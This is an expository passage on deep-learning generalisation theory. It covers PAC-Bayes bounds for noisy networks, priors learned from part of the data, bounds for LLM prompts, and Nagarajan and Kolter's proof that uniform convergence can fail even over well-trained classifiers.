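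The only random event in the proof concerns $P$, so one failure probability $\delta$ covers every posterior at once, including posteriors chosen after seeing the data. As with the bound for sparse networks, the value of the bound depends on the posterior chosen.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger had a tighter form in 2001. It replaces the squared gap with the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$:

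$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Solving this inequality numerically gives the largest possible $R(Q)$. The result differs most from McAllester's form when the empirical risk is near zero, as it usually is for trained networks. With an empirical risk of 0 and a right-hand side of 0.1, the population risk is at most 0.095, while McAllester's form gives 0.22.

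### Noise that the network tolerates

Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at $w_0$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, and let the posterior have the same shape but centre $w$. For a draw $v$ from the posterior, the logarithm of the ratio of densities is $(\|v-w_0\|^2-\|v-w\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. The average of $\|v-w_0\|^2$ is $\|w-w_0\|^2+d\sigma^2$ and the average of $\|v-w\|^2$ is $d\sigma^2$, so the terms in $d$ cancel:

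$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 10 and $n=50{,}000$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$ on each weight, the divergence is 5,000 and the square root in McAllester's bound is 0.22. Doubling the noise cuts the divergence to 1,250 and the square root to 0.11. With $\sigma=0.01$, the square root is 2.2. More noise always shrinks this term but raises the empirical risk, so the best bound comes from the largest noise the network can take without making many more mistakes on the training set.

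The number of weights still matters, because the length of the noise vector grows with it. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each of a million coordinates has a length of about 100, ten times the distance that training covered. The network can tolerate this noise only if the training error stays low in most directions over a wide region around $w$. The idea that networks in such flat regions generalise is older than these bounds. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that the weights at a sharp minimum must be specified more precisely than those at a flat one.

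A posterior can also give each weight its own variance $s_j$. The divergence then gains a cost for each weight whose variance differs from the prior's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big(\frac{s_j}{\sigma^2}-1-\ln\frac{s_j}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The KL divergence in the bound grows by about 1.8 nats for each weight whose posterior keeps the prior's centre but needs a standard deviation ten times smaller. Weights that do not matter can keep both the prior's centre and its variance, so they add nothing.

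Langford and Rich Caruana used PAC-Bayes in 2001 to bound the error of networks with two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples. They tested each weight separately to see how much noise it could take before the training error rose by, say, 1%. Dziugaite and Roy explain that this test fails in a network with a million weights because hardly any weight affects the error on its own.

### Dziugaite and Roy's procedure

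They turned MNIST into a two-label problem, with digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9. Their ReLU networks had one to three hidden layers of 300 to 1,200 units. They trained each network with SGD for 20 passes over the 55,000 images, which brought the training error to 0.2% or less.

They centred the Gaussian prior at the random weights $w_0$ from which SGD had started. Centring it at zero gave much worse bounds. The divergence from a zero-centred prior includes a penalty for picking out one of the equivalent orderings of the hidden units, whereas random initialisation picks one before the data are seen. For a prior that treats all orderings alike, this penalty can be as large as $\ln(600!)$, or about 3,240, for a single layer of 600 units.

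They then gave each weight a noise variance $s_j$ and, starting from the SGD solution, used gradient descent to minimise the bound. The objective was the training loss of the noisy network plus the square-root term, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. At each of the 200,000 steps, they drew new noise and updated the centre $w$, the variances $s_j$ and the prior variance $\sigma^2$.

The prior variance can't depend on the data, so to choose it after training they divided $\delta$ over a grid, as the norm bounds do. They restricted $\sigma^2$ to the values $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j=1,2,3,\dots$ and gave the $j$th value a share $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. At the starting value of $\sigma^2$, about 0.0025, this adds about 12 to a numerator of more than 5,000.

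Finally, to evaluate the bound, they estimated the randomised network's training error from 150,000 draws of the weights, because it can't be calculated exactly. They added a margin for sampling error and put the result into the kl form of the theorem. The final bounds hold with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Test error, randomised network | Divergence | Bound |
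|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135% |

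The bounds for true labels are below the 50% error rate of guessing, so they are informative even by the stricter standard, but they are about five times the actual error. For the smallest divergence in the table, McAllester's square-root form would have given about 24.5% instead of 16.1%. The bounds grow slowly with network size. The two-layer network with 1,200 units per layer has seven times as many weights as the one with 300, and its bound is 22.3%, compared with 17.0%.

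The last row shows the random-label test that Zhang and colleagues had used a year earlier. The divergence was 39 times larger and the bound was vacuous, as it has to be for random labels. Specifying the weights took far more information from the data when there was no pattern to learn. The optimiser reached a randomised network with a training error of 11%, although the ideal solution was to stop fitting the labels and return to the prior.

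Dziugaite and Roy also computed a norm-based Rademacher bound for a network with 600 hidden units on the same task. The bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass over the data. When they penalised the norm strongly enough to bring the bound below 1, the bound was still no better than the error rate of guessing, and the training error did not fall below 20%.

### Which network has the guarantee

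These bounds limit the average error of networks drawn from the posterior $Q$, not the error of the network that SGD found. The randomised network makes about twice as many mistakes on test images as the SGD network. Dziugaite and Roy found that the SGD weights were closer to the centre of $Q$ than any of 10,000 draws from it. This makes it plausible that the SGD network is at least as good as its neighbours, and the test errors are consistent with this, but the theorem does not rule out a high error for the SGD network when the average over $Q$ is low.

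For linear classifiers, a bound on the average error of randomly perturbed classifiers also bounds the error of the single classifier at the centre. If the central classifier gets an example wrong, at least half of the perturbed ones do too, because the noise is symmetric, so its error is at most twice the average. Deep networks have no such symmetry. Neyshabur and colleagues shrank the noise until no prediction changed, but this makes the divergence very large. In 2020 Dziugaite and others still reported that most attempts to remove the randomness from a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound failed. In 2026 Bazinet and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring, on extra unlabelled data, how often a certified model and the original network disagree.

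### Priors learned from part of the data

A large divergence means that the prior was a poor guess at the posterior. The theorem allows a prior that depends on the data distribution, as long as it doesn't depend on the sample. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives the example of a prior that favours weights with low population risk, which can't be used in practice because the population risk is unknown.

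A practical alternative is to split the sample. Use one part, $S_1$, to learn the prior, and compute the empirical risk only on the remaining $n_2$ examples, $S_2$. Given $S_1$, the prior is fixed and $S_2$ is a fresh sample, so the proof goes through. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the result as

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_{S_2}(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{S_1})+\ln(2\sqrt{n_2}/\delta)}{n_2}.$$

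The posterior can still use all $n$ examples, because the bound holds for every posterior and only the prior has to be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor give this explanation in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, where they acknowledge that reusing the examples may look like cheating.

The experiments used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers on a transformed input. On Ringnorm, a dataset of 7,400 examples, a prior centred at zero gave a bound of 0.212. Learning the prior's direction from half the training set and choosing its length from ten options cut the bound to 0.109. The test error was 0.026 in both cases. On three other datasets the bound fell by less, for example from 0.198 to 0.150. With a single fixed length, the Ringnorm bound rose to 0.265, because the prior had the right direction but the wrong scale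 and fewer examples were left to evaluate the bound.

Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid losing examples in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018). If the algorithm that chooses the prior barely reacts to any single example, the prior behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution, and an adjusted theorem allows the same data to be used to choose the prior and compute the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues object that the training method in that work has the required privacy only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

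*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a prior learned from part of the sample can give a tighter bound than the best data-free prior, even one chosen with knowledge of the data distribution. For a fixed training algorithm, the data-free prior with the smallest expected divergence is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. In the paper's example, a linear classifier is trained in one pass over 100 noisy points, with step size $1/t$ at point $t$. The best data-free prior gives a vacuous bound, while a prior learned from the first 24 points gives a bound of about 0.15. Those 24 points contribute 98% of the variance of the noise in the final weights, and a data-free prior cannot depend on that noise.

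Real networks behave similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues ran SGD on the whole training set, and also on an initial fraction $\alpha$ of it with the same starting weights and order of examples. The final weights of the two runs were much closer together than those of unrelated runs. Much of the randomness in SGD's result therefore comes from early in training. They centred the prior at the weights from the shorter run and the posterior at the weights from the full run, and got a bound of about 11% on MNIST with all ten digits, where the best published bound had been 46%. The bound got looser the longer SGD ran, since driving the training error lower moved the weights in ways that the shorter run did not predict.

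They then optimised the bound directly, as Dziugaite and Roy had done in 2017, but with learned priors. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 (a 20-layer convolutional network) reached an average error of about 20%, with a bound of about 23%. The same architecture trained with ordinary SGD had an error of about 16%.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues worked on the objective. Minimising McAllester's square-root form is wasteful when the training loss is small, so they derived a form that stays closer to the kl bound there and can still be optimised by gradient descent:

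$$R(Q)\le\Big(\sqrt{\hat R(Q)+c}+\sqrt{c}\Big)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}.$$

With zero empirical risk and $c=0.005$, this bound is 0.02, while the square-root form gives 0.07. Using it with priors learned by ordinary training on a subset of the data gave much tighter bounds than earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with competitive test errors. The new objectives beat the old one on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the training loss stayed large. They call the method self-certified learning because it uses all the data to learn the predictor and some of the same data to certify it.

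If the prior is trained on 90% of the data ($\alpha=0.9$) and the posterior hardly differs from it, the divergence is close to zero and the bound amounts to a held-out test of a finished network on the other 10%. This fairly describes the best CIFAR-10 result, because in the experiments that optimised the bound directly, the error kept falling until $\alpha$ was around 0.9. Dziugaite and colleagues concede that someone who only wants the tightest bound should train on nearly everything and test on a small remainder. They defend learned priors as a tool for understanding, which a held-out test does not offer. I think this defence works when $\alpha$ is small, because much of the training still uses the later data, but is weak at $\alpha=0.9$, where most of the learning happens before the theorem is applied.

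### Prompts in place of weights

The same theorem applies to any set of predictors, including prompts for a large language model. For a single chosen prompt, the divergence is $-\ln P(\text{prompt})$, where the prior $P$ can be the probability a language model assigns to the text. In 2023, researchers used this approach to get tight bounds from large datasets. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found that such priors give vacuous bounds with fewer than about 1,000 examples, and looked for better priors.

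The task was to decide whether an online comment is hate speech, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. Giving the model a sentence describing the task made the prior more informative, which lowered the divergence for the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 to 26.9. A search for the prompt with the smallest bound then found "Is this hate speech?", with a divergence of 17.4, a training error of 13.1% on 160 examples and a test error of 11.2%. The bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, only slightly below the 50% error rate of tossing a coin. Solving the kl inequality numerically with the same values gives about 37%. Both figures are slightly optimistic because the search tested promising prompts on more examples, so the number of examples $n$ depended on the data.

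A search for accuracy alone produced a long prompt that lists race, religion and other characteristics. It had a divergence of 83 and a vacuous bound, but its test error of 14.1% was similar to that of the handwritten prompt. A prior tuned on prompts from an earlier search gave 69.5%, worse than the handwritten sentence.

### A claim of certificates without a parameter count

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, claims to remove the number of weights from the bound. He reports certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% on MNIST for convolutional networks with up to 4.2 million weights, with no data set aside, but the proof does not support these numbers.

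His prior is a distribution over possible data distributions, and training maps each data distribution to weights. Applying the same processing to two distributions can never increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the prior and posterior over weights is at most the divergence between the prior and posterior over data distributions. This step is correct, but the upper bound it gives is infinite, because every draw from his posterior gives positive probability to the exact training images, while draws from a prior with a continuous base distribution almost surely give them none.

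Vashishtha replaces the infinite quantity with one he computes after sorting the examples into 256 cells. Sorting into cells also reduces a divergence, so the divergence over weights and the divergence over cells are both smaller than the same infinite number. The theorem requires the divergence over weights to be smaller than the divergence over cells, but the proof does not show this.

The random-label experiment shows the problem without measure theory. The penalty depends only on how many training images fall into each cell, and in Vashishtha's results it adds 8.7 percentage points to the training error of every network. Shuffling the labels would not change which cells the images fall into, so a network that memorised random labels for all 60,000 digits would get a certificate of about 9% but misclassify 90% of new images.

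## Uniform convergence fails even over well-trained classifiers (2019)

Dziugaite and Roy's informative bounds apply to networks with noisy weights. For the network that SGD itself returns, the norm bounds of 2017 were still vacuous, and Nagarajan and Kolter reported that some of them grew as the training set grew. In the same paper, they proved that for some classifiers no measure of complexity can make a two-sided uniform convergence bound informative. In their examples, uniform convergence fails even over a class in which every classifier has almost no error on new data.

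### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

The largest gap in a class can only fall when the class shrinks, so the natural reply to the random-label experiment is to remove every network that training would never return. Nagarajan and Kolter take this as far as it can go. Fix the training algorithm, its random choices and the data distribution, and write $h_S$ for the classifier that training returns on the sample $S$. A bound may fail with probability $\delta$, so we may also set aside some samples. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of samples that remain, with total probability at least $1-\delta$. The class then contains only the classifiers $h_S$ with $S$ in $\mathcal{T}$, and the tightest possible bound is

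$$B_{\text{tight}}=\inf_{\mathcal{T}:\,P(S\in\mathcal{T})\ge1-\delta}\;\;\sup_{S\in\mathcal{T}}\;\sup_{\tilde S\in\mathcal{T}}\big|R(h_{\tilde S})-\hat R_S(h_{\tilde S})\big|.$$

The classifier in this formula is trained on the sample $\tilde S$, and the empirical risk $\hat R_S$ is its average loss on the sample $S$.

$B_{\text{tight}}$ depends on the unknown distribution, so it serves only as a lower limit on other bounds. If we removed any more classifiers, the class would exclude some that training returns on the samples in $\mathcal{T}$, and the bound would no longer be a guarantee. Any two-sided uniform convergence bound for this algorithm is therefore at least $B_{\text{tight}}$, whatever notion of complexity it uses.

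### One gradient step on signal and noise

The example is a linear classifier for two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has two parts. The signal part, $x_1$, has a few coordinates and equals $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part, $x_2$, is unrelated to the label and has $D$ coordinates, each an independent Gaussian with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is close to 32. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$, so $d$ is $D$ plus the small number of signal weights.

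Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to raise $y\,(w\cdot x)$. The gradient of this quantity is $yx$, so training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label:

$$w_1=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_1^{(i)}=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_2^{(i)}.$$

The signal weights point in exactly the right direction. The noise weights are a record of the training noise.

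The score of a point, $y\,(w\cdot x)$, is positive when the prediction is correct. With $n=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$, the signal adds $4n\|u\|^2=4$ to every score. On a new point, the noise term $w_2\cdot x_2$ has mean zero and variance $32\|w_2\|^2/D\approx 32^2n/D$, so its standard deviation is about 1. The classifier errs only when the noise lowers the score by more than 4, which happens for about 4 new points in 100,000.

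On a training point, the noise is not independent of the weights, because $w_2$ contains that point's own noise. The dot product of this noise with itself adds $\|x_2\|^2\approx32$ to the score, raising it to about 36.

Finally, reverse the sign of the noise part of every training example and keep the signals and labels. Call this flipped copy $S'$. The point's own noise now counts against it:

| Point | Signal | Its own noise | Noise of the other examples | Score |
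|---|---|---|---|---|
| New point | 4 | – | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training point | 4 | +32 | 0, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Its flipped copy | 4 | −32 | 0, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets all 1,000 flipped points wrong. The remaining noise would have to be 28 standard deviations from its mean for the classifier to get even one right.

Flipping the sign of Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so $S'$ is just as likely a sample as $S$. Training on $S'$ would have returned the weights $(w_1,-w_2)$. These have the same length as $(w_1,w_2)$ and the same population risk of about 0.00004, but they misclassify every point of $S$. So for any sample we draw, training could easily have returned a classifier that is almost perfect on new data but wrong on the entire sample. Limiting the length of the weights, or their distance from the starting point, cannot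 exclude one of the two classifiers without excluding the other.

The ordinary norm bound is vacuous here. The learned weights have length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training scores are about 36. At a margin of 36, the Rademacher term is $2\cdot6\sqrt n\cdot5.7/(36\sqrt n)$, or about 1.9 for every $n$.

### Why setting samples aside does not help

For any one classifier, a sample like $S'$ is extremely rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical risk of a fixed classifier on 1,000 examples is within 0.043 of its population risk for at least 95% of samples. If we could exclude different samples for each classifier, we could exclude every flipped copy for the classifier that misclassifies it.

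But a uniform convergence bound allows only one set of exceptions, of total probability $\delta$, for the whole class. Every sample is the flipped copy of another, so the bad samples for all the classifiers together include nearly every sample. For $\mathcal{T}$ to contain no pair $S$ and $S'$, we would have to exclude at least half of all samples, and even that would not be enough. If we keep only samples in which the first noise coordinate of the first example is positive, no pair remains, but we can flip all the other noise coordinates and the classifier still misclassifies the whole copy.

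Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem makes this precise. Let $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta\le1/4$, and let $D$ be at least a constant times both $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap of the trained classifier is at most $\varepsilon$, and yet

$$B_{\text{tight}}\ge1-\varepsilon.$$

The proof is a union bound over four things that could go wrong for a random sample $S$, given any choice of $\mathcal{T}$:

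- $S$ is not in $\mathcal{T}$, which has probability at most $\delta$.
- $S'$ is not in $\mathcal{T}$. This also has probability at most $\delta$, because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.
- $h_S$ has a population risk above $\varepsilon$, with probability at most $\delta$.
- $h_S$ gets some point of $S'$ right, with probability at most $2\delta/3$.

These probabilities add up to less than $4\delta$, which is at most 1. There is therefore at least one sample for which nothing goes wrong. Its classifier $h_S$ belongs to the class, its flipped copy $S'$ belongs to $\mathcal{T}$, and the gap between them is

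$$\big|R(h_S)-\hat R_{S'}(h_S)\big|\ge1-\varepsilon.$$

For $n=1{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the published proof requires about 13 million noise dimensions, although the direct calculation above shows that a million is enough. The theorem also covers the ramp loss, which margin bounds use in place of the error rate. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong answer and falls gradually to 0 as the score rises to a threshold $\gamma$. The conclusion is the same for $\gamma$ up to 1. For larger $\gamma$, the training loss plus the bound is at least 1/2 with probability greater than $\delta$, so the guarantee is no better than chance.

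The example is artificial in that the signal gets weaker as $n$ grows, because $u$ has length $1/\sqrt n$. If we keep the distribution designed for $n=1{,}000$ and collect more data from it, the signal contributes $0.004\,n$ to each score, while a point's own noise still contributes 32. The flipped copy then scores about $0.004\,n-32$, which becomes positive once $n$ passes 8,000, so the flipped copies no longer cause the failure. The failure therefore occurs only in a range of sample sizes where there is enough data to learn the signal but too little for the signal to outweigh the memorised noise.

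### Good classifiers, not memorising ones

Leroux and colleagues give a different reason for this result in their 2026 survey. They argue that no uniform bound over a class chosen in advance can be informative for deep networks, because some networks in the class merely memorise noise. That argument comes from the random-label experiment, and removing the memorising networks from the class would answer it.

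Apart from a negligible share of samples, every classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's class has a population risk of at most $\varepsilon$. Each one stores the noise of its own training sample in $w_2$, but this hardly affects its predictions on new points. The uniform convergence bound fails because different good classifiers are wrong on different samples. The theorem covers only this linear model and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which only the output weights are trained. For the wide network, the number of noise dimensions has to grow only like $\ln n$, whereas the linear proof needs it to grow faster than $n$.

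### A ReLU network on two spheres

The proof uses only the facts that the trained classifier misclassifies all of $S'$ and that $S'$ has the same distribution as an ordinary sample. Constructing such an $S'$ for a trained network therefore shows that uniform convergence fails for it. Nagarajan and Kolter did this experimentally for a ReLU network, on data without separate noise coordinates.

They drew points uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it by SGD, with batches of 64 and a step size of 0.1, until it classified 99% of the training points with a margin of at least 10. As the training set size $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$.

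Nagarajan and Kolter built the bad copy by moving each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and changing its label to match. The data are uniform on each sphere and the two spheres are equally likely, so the copy has the same distribution as a fresh sample. The network misclassified the whole copy at every training-set size, though it had not been trained to do so. In a version on Locus Lab with 500 dimensions, 10,000 hidden units and radii of 1 and 1.2, the error on the copies was 1 or very nearly 1 for training sets of 1,024 to 8,192 points.

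Plots of two-dimensional slices through the space show how this happens. The decision boundary bulges out past the outer sphere around a training point on the inner sphere, and dips inside the inner sphere around a training point on the outer one, so in both cases the nearest point of the opposite class gets the wrong label. Around random test points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, as it should.

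Researchers had found before 2019 that networks trained on such spheres misclassify some points very close to correctly classified ones. Nagarajan explains in his thesis that this alone was not evidence against uniform convergence, because a collection of arbitrary mistakes is not a typical sample. The mistakes have to correspond to the training points, so that together they look like a fresh draw. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) also matches mistakes to training points, and concludes that uniform convergence fails to explain generalisation for quite generic networks on this simple problem. Its argument relies on the projection onto the other sphere leaving the distribution unchanged, which is true only if the two classes are equally common.

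The result depends on the settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the projected copy perfectly. Stopping training early or adding enough data can also make the copy harmless, and bringing the failure back then requires moving the spheres closer together, widening the network or training for longer. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that $B_{\text{tight}}$ is unrealistically strong because it uses full knowledge of the distribution, whereas a practical bound assumes little more than a limit on the length of the inputs. They argue that even when the spheres are far apart, the boundary may bulge slightly around each training point. A practical bound would also have to hold for two imaginary spheres placed inside these bulges, and there it would fail. They call this argument informal, and it depends on bulges that they did not measure in that setting.

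### A conjecture about deep networks

From these examples, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a small scale. The large-scale shape determines the predicted label of almost every new point. The small-scale bulges around the training points are so small that new points almost never land in them, but they are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

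Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate this with very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear classifiers on a large set of random features $\phi(x)$. The learned weights might then split into $w_1+w_2$, as in the linear example. The term $w_1\cdot\phi(x)$ would dominate on most inputs and might have a good uniform bound, while $w_2\cdot\phi(x)$ would fit accidental patterns in one training sample and be negligible almost everywhere else. If so, earlier work may have obtained small bounds for compressed or noisy networks because compression and noise suppress $w_2$.

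This would also explain why the norms grow with $n$, since every additional example adds another bulge. Difficult or mislabelled images could also explain the growth on MNIST, but not on the spheres, where no point is harder than any other. The evidence for the conjecture comes from artificial data, though. Running the same test on photographs would require a transformation that turns a sample of photographs into an equally typical sample that the network gets wrong, and Nagarajan and Kolter constructed such transformations only for distributions they had designed.

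### Which bounds the theorem covers

The examples of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concern learning problems, in which an algorithm has to succeed for every data distribution, while Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns one algorithm on one easy distribution. The two results neither imply nor contradict each other.

Letting a bound's value depend on the weights, as many bounds do, helped a lot for sparse networks but does not help here. For a classifier $h_S$, the smallest value a valid two-sided bound can take is the largest difference between the population risk of $h_S$ and its empirical risk on any sample in $\mathcal{T}$. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the flipped copy $S'$ for most samples $S$, so this value is at least $1-\varepsilon$ for the classifier that training on $S$ returned.

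A class that changes with the sample could avoid this failure if it excluded the classifier trained on $S'$ whenever the sample is $S$. The Locus Lab post notes that existing data-dependent classes limit quantities such as the norms of the network's derivatives on the training data, and that these limits don't rule out that classifier. A class containing only $h_S$ would work, which is what stability arguments amount to. But uniform stability is also useless in the linear example, because it allows the worst possible test point. If that point is the flipped copy of a training example, replacing the example changes the prediction from wrong to right. Stability averaged over ordinary test points doesn't have this problem.

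PAC-Bayes bounds need a separate argument because their usual form is one-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter note that the underlying theorem limits $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|R(Q))$, which is small only when the two risks are close, whichever is larger. They then examine two standard ways of turning the guarantee for a randomised network into one for a single network. One method adds terms for how much the noise changes the loss. In the linear example, the resulting bound is at least about $e^{-3/2}\approx0.22$ for any prior and posterior, so it cannot explain an error of nearly zero. The other method, which Neyshabur and colleagues used, keeps the noise too small to change any prediction. The resulting bound is at least close to 1 when the errors at the chosen margin are small. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that every other method has the same weakness, but they do not prove it.

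The theorem does not affect the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy, because those hold for a randomised network that they trained further to make the bound small. It also does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which Nagarajan and Kolter set aside because networks also generalise without such regularisation.

### Bounds in one direction only

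In all these examples, the bad classifiers do much worse on the sample than on new data, which affects only two-sided bounds. According to the Locus Lab post, one-sided bounds do work in the examples but are hypothetical, because the existing tools are all two-sided. For instance, even when people state the Rademacher bound only as a limit on how far population risk exceeds empirical risk, the same complexity also limits the gap in the other direction, because random signs are equally likely to be plus or minus. The complexity therefore has to be large enough for both directions.

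Ebtekar and colleagues likewise note that the 2019 result concerns classifiers with a high empirical loss and has no one-sided counterpart. For the tightest class, a one-sided bound holds trivially, because if every classifier in the class has a population risk of at most $\varepsilon$, no population risk can exceed an empirical risk by more than $\varepsilon$. But choosing this class requires already knowing that its classifiers have low population risk.

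*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed this advantage by requiring the bound to hold, and the class to contain the trained classifier, with probability at least 3/4 for every distribution in a family. It uses a family because someone designing a bound usually knows the kind of problem but not the answer. Two distributions with opposite signals are enough to remove the advantage.

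In the linear example, the signal part of an input is $-2yu$ in the opposite distribution instead of $2yu$. Reversing the signal of every example in the sample $S$, while keeping the noise and the labels, gives a typical sample from the opposite distribution. Training on it gives the weights $(-w_1,w_2)$. This classifier is excellent on its own distribution, so the class has to include it. On the original sample $S$, it scores about $-4+32=28$ on every point, so its empirical risk is zero. On new points from the original distribution, it scores about $-4$ and is almost always wrong, so this time the test error exceeds the empirical risk, by nearly 1.

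Glasgow and colleagues prove that one-sided bounds must be arbitrarily close to 1 in a setting very close to this one. The signal has length 1, the $D$ noise coordinates each have a standard deviation of about $\sigma$, and the result depends on

$$\kappa=\frac{n}{D\sigma^2}.$$

The signal matters more relative to the noise as $\kappa$ grows. In the linear problem, one-sided uniform convergence fails for $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 if $D$ is large enough compared with $n$. In the 2019 example $\kappa$ is 1/8. If the distribution stays fixed as $n$ grows, $\kappa$ reaches 1 at $n=8{,}000$, the same sample size at which the flipped copies stop causing uniform convergence to fail.

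### How large a margin is large enough

Uniform convergence cannot explain why these classifiers work, so Glasgow and colleagues prove that they work by another method. A classifier's margin is its smallest score on the sample, after scaling the weights to length 1. In many settings, including linear ones, long training by gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, so this classifier is a reasonable stand-in for the result of training.

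Their explanation uses two special weight vectors of length 1. One is the signal direction, which classifies perfectly and has a margin of 1. The other is built only from the training noise. It has a margin of about $1/\sqrt\kappa$ and is no better than chance on new points. A mixture with share $\alpha$ of the signal vector and $\beta$ of the noise vector, where $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$, has the margin

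$$\alpha+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

The margin is largest when $\alpha/\beta=\sqrt\kappa$, so the best classifier always contains some signal, even if most of its margin comes from memorised noise. On a new point the noise vector contributes very little, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and the small share of signal decides the answer. For $\kappa=1/8$, $n=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$, the formula gives:

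| Share of signal, $\alpha$ | Margin | Percentage of the largest margin | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 100% | 0.004% |
| 0 | 2.83 | 94% | 50% |
| −1/3 | 2.33 | 78% | 99.996% |

A classifier can have 78% of the largest possible margin and be wrong almost everywhere. But Glasgow and colleagues prove that for any $\kappa$ above 0 and a large enough $D$, every classifier whose margin is within some small fraction of the largest has an error of at most $e^{-n/(36D\sigma^4)}+e^{-n/8}$. The constants are loose. The bound is about 0.65 with the numbers in the table, but it falls to 0.013 with ten million dimensions and the same $\kappa$.

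The table also shows why classical margin bounds fail here. These have the form $G/\gamma^p$, where $\gamma$ is the margin, $G$ is a constant and $p$ is usually 1 or 2. A valid bound must be almost 1 for the classifier in the last row. At the largest margin, the bound is smaller by a factor of $(3/2.33)^p$, so it is still at least 0.78 for $p=1$ and 0.60 for $p=2$, although the true error is 0.00004. A bound that falls smoothly with the margin cannot match such a sudden change in the error.

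Glasgow and colleagues prove similar results for a two-layer network. Each input contains one of four signals, $\pm\mu_1$ or $\pm\mu_2$, plus noise. The label is $+1$ for the first pair and $-1$ for the second, so no linear classifier can solve the problem. The hidden units output $\max(0,t)^h$, with $h$ strictly between 1 and 2, and training changes only the hidden weights. One-sided uniform convergence fails for $\kappa$ below 4. If $\sigma$ is small, classifiers close to the largest margin generalise for $\kappa$ above a threshold that simplifies to $2^{1+2/h}-4$. For $h=1.5$ this threshold is about 1.04, so for $\kappa$ between 1.04 and 4 these classifiers generalise but uniform convergence cannot explain why. Below the lower threshold, some classifier arbitrarily close to the largest margin has an error of exactly 1/2.

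For ordinary ReLU units ($h=1$), both thresholds are 4 and the range disappears, so the proof does not cover the activation function used in the spheres experiment. Glasgow and colleagues also leave open whether gradient descent on a non-linear network gets close enough to the largest margin for their guarantee to apply. Nor do they settle what happens when the inputs have fewer dimensions than there are examples, as on the spheres with the larger training sets.

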